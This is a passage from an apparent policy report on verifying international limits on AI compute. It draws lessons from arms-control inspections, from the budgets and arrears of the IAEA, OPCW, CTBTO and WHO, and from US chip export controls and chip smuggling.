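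In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) think such fears are the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Their model treats inspections as free. They reason that inspectors usually cost very little compared with an arms race or a war, and they suspect that few deals have failed because monitoring was too expensive.

### Too little access to reassure, or too much to be safe

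In the model, one state could secretly build new weapons, and a rival wants assurance that it isn't doing so. Monitoring deters the first state from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k is what the attempt costs, and G is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished. The rival detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for complying, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

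Suppose an attempt to cheat costs a state 1 and has a 10% chance of a success worth 50, for an expected gain of about 4. If the reward for complying is 10, the rival must detect at least a third of attempts to deter cheating. Satellites and spies might catch only 20%, so the state would have to admit inspectors, who might also notice its stockpiles and weak points. If inspections good enough to catch more than 25% of attempts would also let the rival learn how to attack profitably, no level of access could satisfy both sides. If that danger began only at 50%, any detection rate between 33% and 50% would work.

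Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to sensitive places, such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

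Britain opposed inspections between the world wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want other countries to find out. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without permission.

These cases are good evidence of what officials feared, but weaker evidence that states would otherwise have reached agreements. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and some might have gone ahead even if inspections had revealed nothing beyond compliance. As Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it matters whether they can verify one.

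### Where data centres fall

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, have examined why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They use two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use it. When the two uses look alike, inspectors must look more closely, and when a technology is everywhere, they see more secrets as they do so. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies this way:

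| Military use | Integration | Examples | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | Production of nuclear fuel | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
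| Hard to distinguish | High | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost nothing that anyone can verify |

They expect AI to belong in the last row, because military AI software will probably look like civilian software and both will have many uses. The hardware may be easier to control. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it is hard to tell which by looking at it, while a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is at least a large physical installation.

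How distinguishable a data centre is depends on the rule. Power readings can often tell training from serving customers, which would help inspectors enforce a limit on the size of training runs. They can't show whether a model is meant for a weapons laboratory or a phone app, so a ban on military uses would be much harder to check. Integration is high under either rule, since one cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Data centres would therefore probably belong with warships and aircraft under a limit on training runs, and with cyber weapons under a ban on military uses.

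A government could make its declared data centres less integrated by moving secret work elsewhere. Inspections would then reveal fewer secrets, but the separate military sites would be the obvious place to cheat.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious events on Soviet soil. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that American officials at first usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors there. By the end of 1962 they thought 8 to 10 would be enough, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was open to two or three. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven,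 according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

Confusion made the gap harder to close. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets concluded from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

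But the two sides also disagreed about what inspectors might see. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on their way to a site. He added that he wasn't sure he understood why inspections gave Khrushchev so much difficulty. Five months earlier, his ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had written in a cable reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and probably cared even more about concealing his relative weakness. Khrushchev later said in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower's government had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

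On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told British and American envoys that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman, the American envoy, reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Three weeks later the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These bans required no inspections, and underground testing continued.

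By July 1965, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that three inspections a year could detect as much as seven could have in 1963. Better seismology had closed the gap between the two sides' numbers in two years, but by then the Soviets had withdrawn their offer of two or three inspections, and spending more on detection could not by itself bring it back. Besides secrecy, the ban faced opposition from the US military chiefs, partly because they thought that small tests would escape detection and so never prompt a request for an inspection.

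### Better analysis and less revealing tools

The War on the Rocks article starts from this dispute and considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold. Better analysis would help each side find undeclared runs, but it would also let each side learn more from the records the other hands over to prove compliance. A series of reports on total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to estimate when the next model would be ready.

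A government that shared such records in 2027 could not know what its rival's AI would be able to infer from them in 2030. It might therefore share less as AI improved, even if the records and the inspectors stayed the same.

The test-ban history suggests that the effect of better technology on the secrecy problem depends on which tools improve. Better seismometers allowed the Americans to ask for fewer on-site visits. Tools that work from outside a country can reduce the access that monitors need, whereas tools that extract more from shared records make those records riskier to share. AI will probably improve both kinds of tool.

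The most promising reply is to build instruments that disclose only whether a party kept the rule. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. For the eventual treaty, it devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving one Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

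The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues designed for data centres would work on a similar principle. It would partly answer Khrushchev's objection about the cat, because the host could see for itself that the inspectors received only hashes, not the data. The War on the Rocks article calls this property *filterability*, meaning that the evidence of compliance is separate from the secrets and the inspected party can verify that it is.

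The missile sensor shows that rivals will accept a filter of this kind for one factory and one type of object. Nobody has shown that a filter would work for a whole data centre when one state is trying to hide a training run and the other is trying to steal secrets, and the War on the Rocks article calls that conjecture. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a device but not yet built it. Their design does not cover the secure facility that would check the sampled data, although that facility would have to process the secrets. They avoid relying on a mutually trusted processor because, according to a survey they cite, no single way of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

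Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews, which may be among the most revealing methods, since an engineer can hardly explain a training run without saying something about how it worked. A regime that began today would have to rely heavily on such methods and on ordinary inspections.

A neutral agency could help by reporting only its verdict. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the problem in principle. But a state might doubt the agency's impartiality or expect its rival to infiltrate it, as the Americans reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

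### Telling secrecy from free-riding

Free-riding and secrecy call for different remedies. Suppose a state would gain $100 million a year from a monitoring regime and owe $10 million in dues, but expects inspections of its data centres to expose secrets worth $300 million. Joining would leave it $210 million worse off. If other members paid its dues, it would still lose $200 million, so it would stay out. If a new inspection method cut the loss from exposure to $60 million, the state would gain $30 million after paying its own dues, so it would join. In Gan's model of a pause, this exposure would act like an extra monitoring cost that outsiders couldn't cover by paying the inspectors.

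Penalties could also work if they hurt the state more than exposure would. In this example, losing chip supplies would have to cost it more than $210 million a year. But Iraq kept obstructing inspectors despite sanctions and air strikes, so even severe penalties may fail when inspections threaten a government's survival.

Since both causes produce thin monitoring, other members would need to watch how a state behaved when conditions changed:

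| Observation | Free-riding would suggest | Secrecy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Dues and access | It pays too little but admits inspectors | It pays in full but refuses access |
| Others offer to pay for its monitoring | It monitors more | It changes little |
| Others offer a less revealing method at the same price | It changes little | It accepts more monitoring |
| Other members contribute more | It cuts its own contribution | It changes little |
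| Where its monitoring is thinnest | Where checks are expensive | At military sites and leading laboratories |
| Who would inspect | It doesn't mind | It prefers a neutral agency to a rival |

A single observation could mislead, because a government that wanted to save money might cite national security as a more respectable excuse, and one that owed dues might also have real secrets. Offering the government a free device that reveals less would be a better test, because accepting it would require no spending and give up little secrecy.

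A state breaking the agreement would also pay its dues and refuse access. It would probably refuse the less revealing device too, since the device would expose what it was hiding. But an honest state might also refuse the device if it suspected that its rival had tampered with it, and the rival could then mistake the refusal for evidence of cheating, as American officials did with Iraq.

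## How states have funded inspection and surveillance in other fields

Governments have paid for international monitoring since the 1950s, so their record is a test of the prediction that they would pay too little. Most monitoring bodies rely mainly on assessed contributions (membership payments set by an agreed formula) and supplement them with voluntary gifts. Members can't lawfully choose to pay nothing, as states can in the contribution models, but they can vote for a small budget or fail to pay their share of the budget they voted for.

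### Nuclear inspections on a flat budget

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It reports that in 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Its budget document, *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), allocates €172.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, which is 39% of the regular budget and roughly €130,000 for each of those sites.

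The secretariat had proposed a budget that kept up with prices. Members agreed only to keep the 2026 budget at the 2025 amount in euros, and planned the same for 2027. The agency's pricing formula called for increases of 3.8% a year, made up of forecast inflation plus a correction of 1.8 percentage points. By that formula, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less verification than the 2025 budget did. Counting forecast inflation alone, it will buy about 4% less. The agency was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities, and it expected both to grow.

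The agency also lists €51.3 million of verification work for 2026 as "unfunded", which means it will ask for voluntary contributions. Nearly a quarter of the verification plan therefore depends on these contributions. Nuclear security, the work of protecting material from thieves and terrorists, has much less assured funding. Members' dues cover €7.3 million of it, and the agency has to find the other €43 million.

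These figures don't prove that the IAEA has too little money for its task. A secretariat has its own reasons to ask for more, and the agency has kept inspecting. But safeguards agreements oblige it to inspect, so it can't simply drop visits when money is short. The EU (2026) told the other members that meeting these obligations would probably require more funding. It also warned that repeated flat budgets were unsustainable, but then accepted another one "in the spirit of consensus".

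Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, trace the flat budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest, mostly Western, contributors. Since the 1980s, the group has pressed UN bodies not to increase their budgets, regardless of what each body does. When its members considered a programme vital, they paid for it through voluntary contributions. The United States has long been a major voluntary donor to the IAEA, and China has become one too.

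The governments that hold the budget down also pay most of it, so this is not quite free-riding. Suppose inspectors ask for €10 million for extra inspections that all members together value at €30 million. A state that covers 25% of the cost would pay €2.5 million. If it values them at only €2 million, it will object, and where members decide by consensus, its objection blocks the increase. The budget then rises only as far as the least willing large payer will accept. Voluntary contributions make up some of the shortfall, but Carlson and Tilemann worry that they also give donors too much influence over what the agency does.

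Poorer members hold the budget down for a different reason. The G77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, wants the agency to treat the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology, safety and safeguards as equally important. A government that would rather have cancer clinics than inspectors wants less inspection than the United States does, so its reluctance to pay for more is not free-riding.

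### The largest payers pay late

In 2026, members' failure to pay the dues they had agreed to was a more urgent problem for the IAEA than a flat budget, which an agency can at least plan around. At one point €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. An EU statement called the increase unprecedented. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

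The EU supports a larger reserve fund, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of the outstanding dues.

Large contributors to the IAEA are paying late, whereas the simple contribution model predicts that the state with the most at stake pays and small states hold back. The United States and China owe 45% of the budget between them, and Carlson and Tilemann report that both have increasingly paid late, while Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time. According to the EU's statement *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), all EU members had paid in full by November 2025, but more than half of the IAEA's members had yet to pay at the time of the statement. These include smaller debtors, but even a hundred small debts affect an agency's cash much less than one large debt.

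American politics explains much of this. Republican administrations and legislators have long criticised the UN as wasteful and sometimes withheld money. By January 2026 the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, while the next largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. That month Donald Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, which he said wasted taxpayers' money and undermined American independence.

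Grossi, who was running for UN secretary-general, said in August that he didn't find the American withholding illogical, although he called the dues an obligation. A country that pays 22% to 25% of an institution's budget and dislikes its direction may use the money as leverage. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that he also said the other large contributors privately agreed with much of the American criticism, and that none was offering to pay in the United States' place. In the simple model, the next most concerned state steps in when one withdraws, but no state has done so at the UN.

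China's delays in paying the IAEA are harder to explain. China had paid its UN dues up to the beginning of 2026, so general hostility to international bodies can't account for the delays. It may want influence over the agency, or it may have noticed that the United States pays late without much consequence.

Some gaps in the IAEA's inspections have little to do with money. The agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, Grossi told its board (IAEA, 2026). By September, inspectors were working at the Bushehr power plant but still couldn't return to other facilities, and higher dues would not have gotten them access.

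A less noticed gap involves states with very little nuclear material, some of which still use an old agreement that suspends their duty to file a first report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw sound conclusions about them. Its board approved a stricter text in 2005, so these governments have had more than twenty years to adopt it, and doing so would require little of most of them. Neglect probably explains many of these cases better than secrecy or poverty does, though a government with something to hide would also find the old text convenient.

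### The chemical weapons crisis

In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons, could no longer absorb unpaid dues. Its 193 members had set a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 inspections of chemical industry sites (OPCW, 2025). The sum was modest, but nothing in the budget decision suggests that it was too small for the planned inspections.

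The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did not receive about €20 million of its funding. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* reports that the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told every division to pause operational work from that date. The organisation had already spent its €8 million reserve. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If it paid nothing more before the November meeting, it owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall.

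The pause threatens work that members wanted done. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government never declared. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW may now have to stop helping to destroy them. Members had chosen to fund the Syrian mission mainly through voluntary contributions, with less than €0.5 million set aside for it in a special fund for 2026. But voluntary money for a mission is of limited use if the organisation can't pay for the staff and logistics it needs.

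Germany gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) €1.4 million in November, and Spain gave €350,000. The two gifts covered less than a tenth of the funding gap, and both were earmarked for purposes such as Syria and training, so they could not pay for general running costs, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*. Donors who distrust an organisation's management, or want credit for a visible project, have good reason to earmark their gifts, which leaves expenses such as accountants and electricity without voluntary funding.

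The United States seems more likely to have withheld €13.6 million in OPCW dues because of domestic politics and a wish to control spending than as a plan to let others pay, although the effect on the OPCW is the same. It can afford the dues, and secrecy is a poor explanation because not paying gives American plants no special protection from inspectors. Washington also seems to value the work. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department has said the two agencies whose funding it was reportedly limiting directly advance American security and economic interests. According to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), the department told the Washington Post that it supported the OPCW's mission but was continually assessing whether the organisation spent American taxpayers' money responsibly.

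The United States was not the only debtor, as 32 members had been in arrears a year earlier. Late payment does damage because the OPCW often receives the money too late to spend in the year it was meant for. Such payments made up most of its past "cash surpluses", which might lead an outsider reading the accounts to conclude that the organisation had more money than it needed. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million.

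A 2024 United Nations report on the conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty found that a few states still hadn't paid very small amounts due since 1995. Forgetfulness and the lack of any serious consequence are enough to explain debts this small.

### A sensor network for a treaty that isn't in force

The nuclear test ban's record is more encouraging. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The United States and China have signed but not ratified.

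States nevertheless built most of the monitoring system. The treaty requires verification to be ready when it enters into force, so in 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission, known as the CTBTO, gave it a secretariat, and began funding it through contributions set by a formula. The commission planned 337 facilities worldwide and has completed about nine-tenths of them. They use seismometers to detect underground explosions, underwater microphones to monitor the oceans, and other equipment to detect very low-frequency sound in the air and collect radioactive particles and gases. The secretariat had 340 staff in July 2025 and a budget of $139.3 million for that year (CTBTO, 2025).

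NBC Namibia reports that the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about thirty times as powerful. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

The network was easier to fund than inspections for several reasons. A seismometer in Australia can detect a nuclear test in Asia without anyone entering a military site, so the network exposes few secrets. Signatories receive its data, which also help with tsunami warnings and earthquake research, so governments benefit from their spending even if the treaty never takes effect. Abandoning a station would also waste the money states have already spent on it.

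On-site inspection, the intrusive part of the system, has fared worse. Inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so for now they can only practise, as the organisation planned to do in Namibia in October and November 2026. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration, which opposed ratification, kept paying for the sensors but stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections. Governments can evidently fund only the parts of a monitoring regime that serve them.

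The CTBTO's network is proving harder to maintain than to build. In a 2024 speech, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, warned members that staying at the current level of funding "won't work" and put their billion-dollar investment at high risk (CTBTO, 2024). A year later, members nevertheless froze the budget for 2026 and 2027. The CTBTO (2026) now calls voluntary support "increasingly critical". Some signatories also owe dues. The EU noted that collection had improved slightly since the end of 2025 but still asked for contingency plans in case the money did not arrive.

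So far the funding has been enough for the network to keep detecting explosions, which is its basic task, but old equipment could fail in a few years. This kind of under-provision tempts governments because they save money now and any failures may happen under a later government.

### Biological weapons and the inspectorate nobody created

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but creates no inspectorate for states to fund. A support unit with a handful of staff in Geneva organises meetings and collects yearly declarations. For most of the convention's life, fewer than half the members submitted one. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

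Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheater, because a laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. It also argued that visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies.

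The cost of inspectors played little part in that decision. An organisation on the scale of the OPCW would have cost each rich country a few million dollars a year. Vaynman and Volpe would expect verification to fail in biotechnology for much the same reasons the United States gave. Free-riding may still have mattered a little. Other governments could have set up an inspectorate without the United States after 2001 but did not, although it would have been much less useful to them.

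### Disease surveillance at home

Unlike the bodies above, which all send inspectors or run their own sensors, the International Health Regulations depend mainly on what each government does at home. This makes them the best precedent for chip registers and domestic data-centre checks. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and they bind 196 states. Each state must be able to detect outbreaks, investigate them and respond. It must also assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency.

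States were supposed to have these capacities by 2012. Most asked for more time, and by late 2014 only 64 had told the WHO that they met the standard, based on their own judgement. Governments assess themselves in a yearly questionnaire. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite a team of foreign and domestic experts to score each capacity from one to five, and more than a hundred countries have done so.

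Researchers who compared the two kinds of score have usually found that governments rated themselves higher than the outside teams did. The gap comes partly from different questions, especially in the early years, when governments mostly reported whether something existed and the experts assessed how well it worked. A ministry can truthfully report that it has a surveillance plan even if no clinic follows it. The external reviews are also biased, because governments volunteer for them and know when the team is coming.

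The lowest scores are mostly in low-income countries, particularly in Africa, and in tasks that ordinary health services seldom perform, such as handling chemical and radiation emergencies or screening at borders. Poverty explains most of this. A government that can't staff its maternity wards isn't free-riding when it has too few laboratories to identify a new virus. Rich countries would also benefit from those laboratories and could pay for them, as the weakest-link model suggests they should.

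States have recently cut funding for international health work, including disease surveillance. Foreign aid for health fell by 30% to 40% between 2023 and 2025, according to Expansión's *¿Pandemia por H2N3 K?* (2025). In a WHO survey of 108 low- and middle-income countries in March 2025, some reported that the cuts had reduced essential services, including disease surveillance, by up to 70%. The WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and still needed to raise $1.7 billion of that. The Trump administration had refused to pay the agreed US dues for 2024 and 2025, and has since withdrawn the United States from the organisation.

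How other countries respond to a finding can also discourage surveillance. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and told the world, and dozens of countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. South Africa was worse off for giving a warning that helped everyone else. A country that expects such treatment has a reason to look less carefully or report more slowly, even if someone else pays for its laboratories.

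High preparedness scores don't guarantee good performance. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent assessment, ranked the United States the best prepared country in the world. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The country did have strong laboratories and experts, but the index could not measure whether leaders would act on what they were told.

### Do large allies carry the small ones?

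In their 1966 paper *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used military alliances to test Olson's theory. Deterrence protects all members of an alliance, and each decides its own military budget. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected large allies, which have more to protect, to spend a bigger share of their income than small ones.

"An Economic Theory of Alliances" compared NATO members in 1964 and found, as expected, that larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. The correlation was moderate but statistically significant. The United States spent about 9% and Luxembourg less than 2%. Portugal was small and poor but spent nearly 8%, because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. That spending served Portugal's own interests, much as a state today serves its own interests when it searches for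 a rival's data centres.

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that large countries would bear a disproportionate share of an alliance's costs, but they did not find this for NATO's shared airfields, pipelines and other infrastructure, where members split the costs by negotiated percentages. The IAEA's budget is similar. The formula in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the largest payer a basic rate of 25%, close to the American share of world output. A formula can thus remove the disproportion, as long as members pay what they are assessed.

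Later studies have given the theory less support. Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) found that the link between size and defence share had weakened since the late 1960s. NATO no longer relied almost entirely on American nuclear weapons, so allies needed conventional forces to protect their own territory. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) studied how European allies' budgets responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. They found plenty of free-riding, but no sign that the smaller allies did more of it.

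Recent figures show the same pattern. In 2014 only three members met NATO's target of spending 2% of national income on defence. NATO estimates that every member with armed forces met it in 2025, and that Poland spent about 4.5% and Lithuania about 4%, compared with about 3.2% for the United States. Both are much closer to the Russian army than the United States is, though they are much smaller countries. American threats to withdraw protection also pushed the allies to spend more. Comparisons with the United States are inexact because much of its defence budget pays for forces in Asia.

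How much a country pays therefore seems to depend less on its size than on how threatened its government feels and what it gets for itself. If this carries over to AI, a small country that feared a catastrophe might pay generously, while a large one that didn't might pay very little, even if it had a lot to lose.

### How AI compute differs

States might find a small AI inspectorate affordable by these standards. The IAEA's regular verification budget, the OPCW's verification budget and the whole budget of the test-ban organisation total about $365 million a year. In the earlier illustration, staff to inspect 50 data centres cost $125 million, about a third of that total. Staff for 500 would cost $1.25 billion, more than three times the total. But the illustration assumes ten inspectors per site. The IAEA spends only roughly €130,000 per site because it visits most sites only occasionally.

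The IAEA directs most of its inspections at states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian facilities to open. An agency monitoring AI compute would inspect these two countries the most, because most of the compute is there, and they would also be its largest payers. If either fell behind with its dues, the agency would have to cut inspections of the most important sites, and other members could not easily tell a budget dispute from an attempt to hide something.

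Poverty should hinder compute monitoring much less than it hinders disease surveillance. Viruses can emerge anywhere, but Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, which are rich and mostly based in rich countries. The exception would be a poorer country that rents out chips and has few officials able to audit them. Training its regulators would cost far less than building disease laboratories across a continent.

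A frozen budget would do more harm to an agency monitoring compute than to the IAEA, however. Nuclear plants last for decades, so the IAEA's work grows slowly, and two years without a budget increase reduce its buying power by a few per cent. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which amounts to sixteenfold growth over a two-year budget. The number of sites would grow much more slowly, but an agency that had to wait for consensus every two years could still end up with outdated equipment and an outdated threshold.

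Governments monitoring AI compute also start with less independent evidence than health officials have. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own reports of their compute use, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Experience with health questionnaires suggests that such reports will make companies look better than they are, even when nobody is lying.

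The test-ban network is the most useful precedent for what states could do before they agree on a treaty. They could pay for satellite searches, shared records and trial equipment now, and leave inspections until later. But seismometers work from thousands of kilometres away, while most instruments that could show what a data centre is computing must sit inside it or on its power supply. Ansari argues that this equipment only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do, rather than prevent it. That standard is probably cheaper to meet, though someone would still have to visit regularly to check for signs of tampering.

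## What chip export controls show about monitoring across borders

The United States already tries to control where advanced AI chips go after they leave the country. Its officials license sales, ask who the buyers are, and visit some of them abroad to check what happened to the chips. This is the closest working example of monitoring AI compute across borders, but the United States sets the rules alone, for its own security, and doesn't open American data centres to anyone in return.

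The controls are also meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, whether or not those companies would do anything dangerous with it. A country that helps is therefore protecting an American advantage more than its own safety. A country that does little to help may not be free-riding, because it may not want what the monitoring produces.

### From licence to inspection

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Before shipping advanced chips, an exporter has to work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and where the buyer is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad has needed a licence since 2023.

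BIS considers the parties to the sale and the risk that someone will divert the chips to China or use them for military AI. According to Mondaq (2026), which republishes law firms' advice, the exporter must get the licence and the recipient must keep the chips from unauthorised users. Officers may check before they grant a licence or after delivery. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that officers visited Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in June 2025 to verify its goods, its documents and how it used the equipment.

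Chip smugglers use a declared buyer to hide the real one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute governance, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, perhaps before an officer comes to check. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000.

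### Twenty-five officers abroad

BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, all but 54 after delivery, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number of these officers at 25, so each would have done about 65 checks on average. The checks covered everything BIS controls, not only AI chips.

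Commerce OIG (2026), the department's inspector general, found that post-shipment checks reach less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. If officers checked 1% of shipments at random and fined smugglers they caught twice the shipment's value, the expected fine would be only 2% of that value, which a smuggler could recover with a small mark-up. Actual deterrence should be stronger, because officers target suspicious shipments, investigators have other sources, and offenders can go to prison for up to 20 years. But in a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, Commerce OIG found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check.

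Congress gave BIS $235 million for 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The request would raise the number of officers abroad to more than 65 and add 290 investigators at home. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

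The shortage was partly Washington's own doing. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for the bureau, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress's auditors also found that BIS hadn't made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a great deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Officials replied that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. The United States wrote the controls for its own benefit, so free-riding can't explain much of this, and a government can evidently neglect even monitoring that it wants for itself.

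### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months. IFP forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). As mentioned earlier, Epoch AI estimated that they could already make up about a third. Although IFP's figure is a forecast and Epoch AI's describes existing chips, a gap this large suggests that nobody outside the smuggling networks knows the total.

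Smuggling may not be the main way China gets around the controls. IFP expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from renting chips abroad, which was legal until November 2026. The Commerce Department may also have created a loophole. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) reports that for almost a year, companies may have believed they could sell the best chips to Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. The department issued guidance against this on 31 May 2026. It is unclear how many chips companies had shipped by then.

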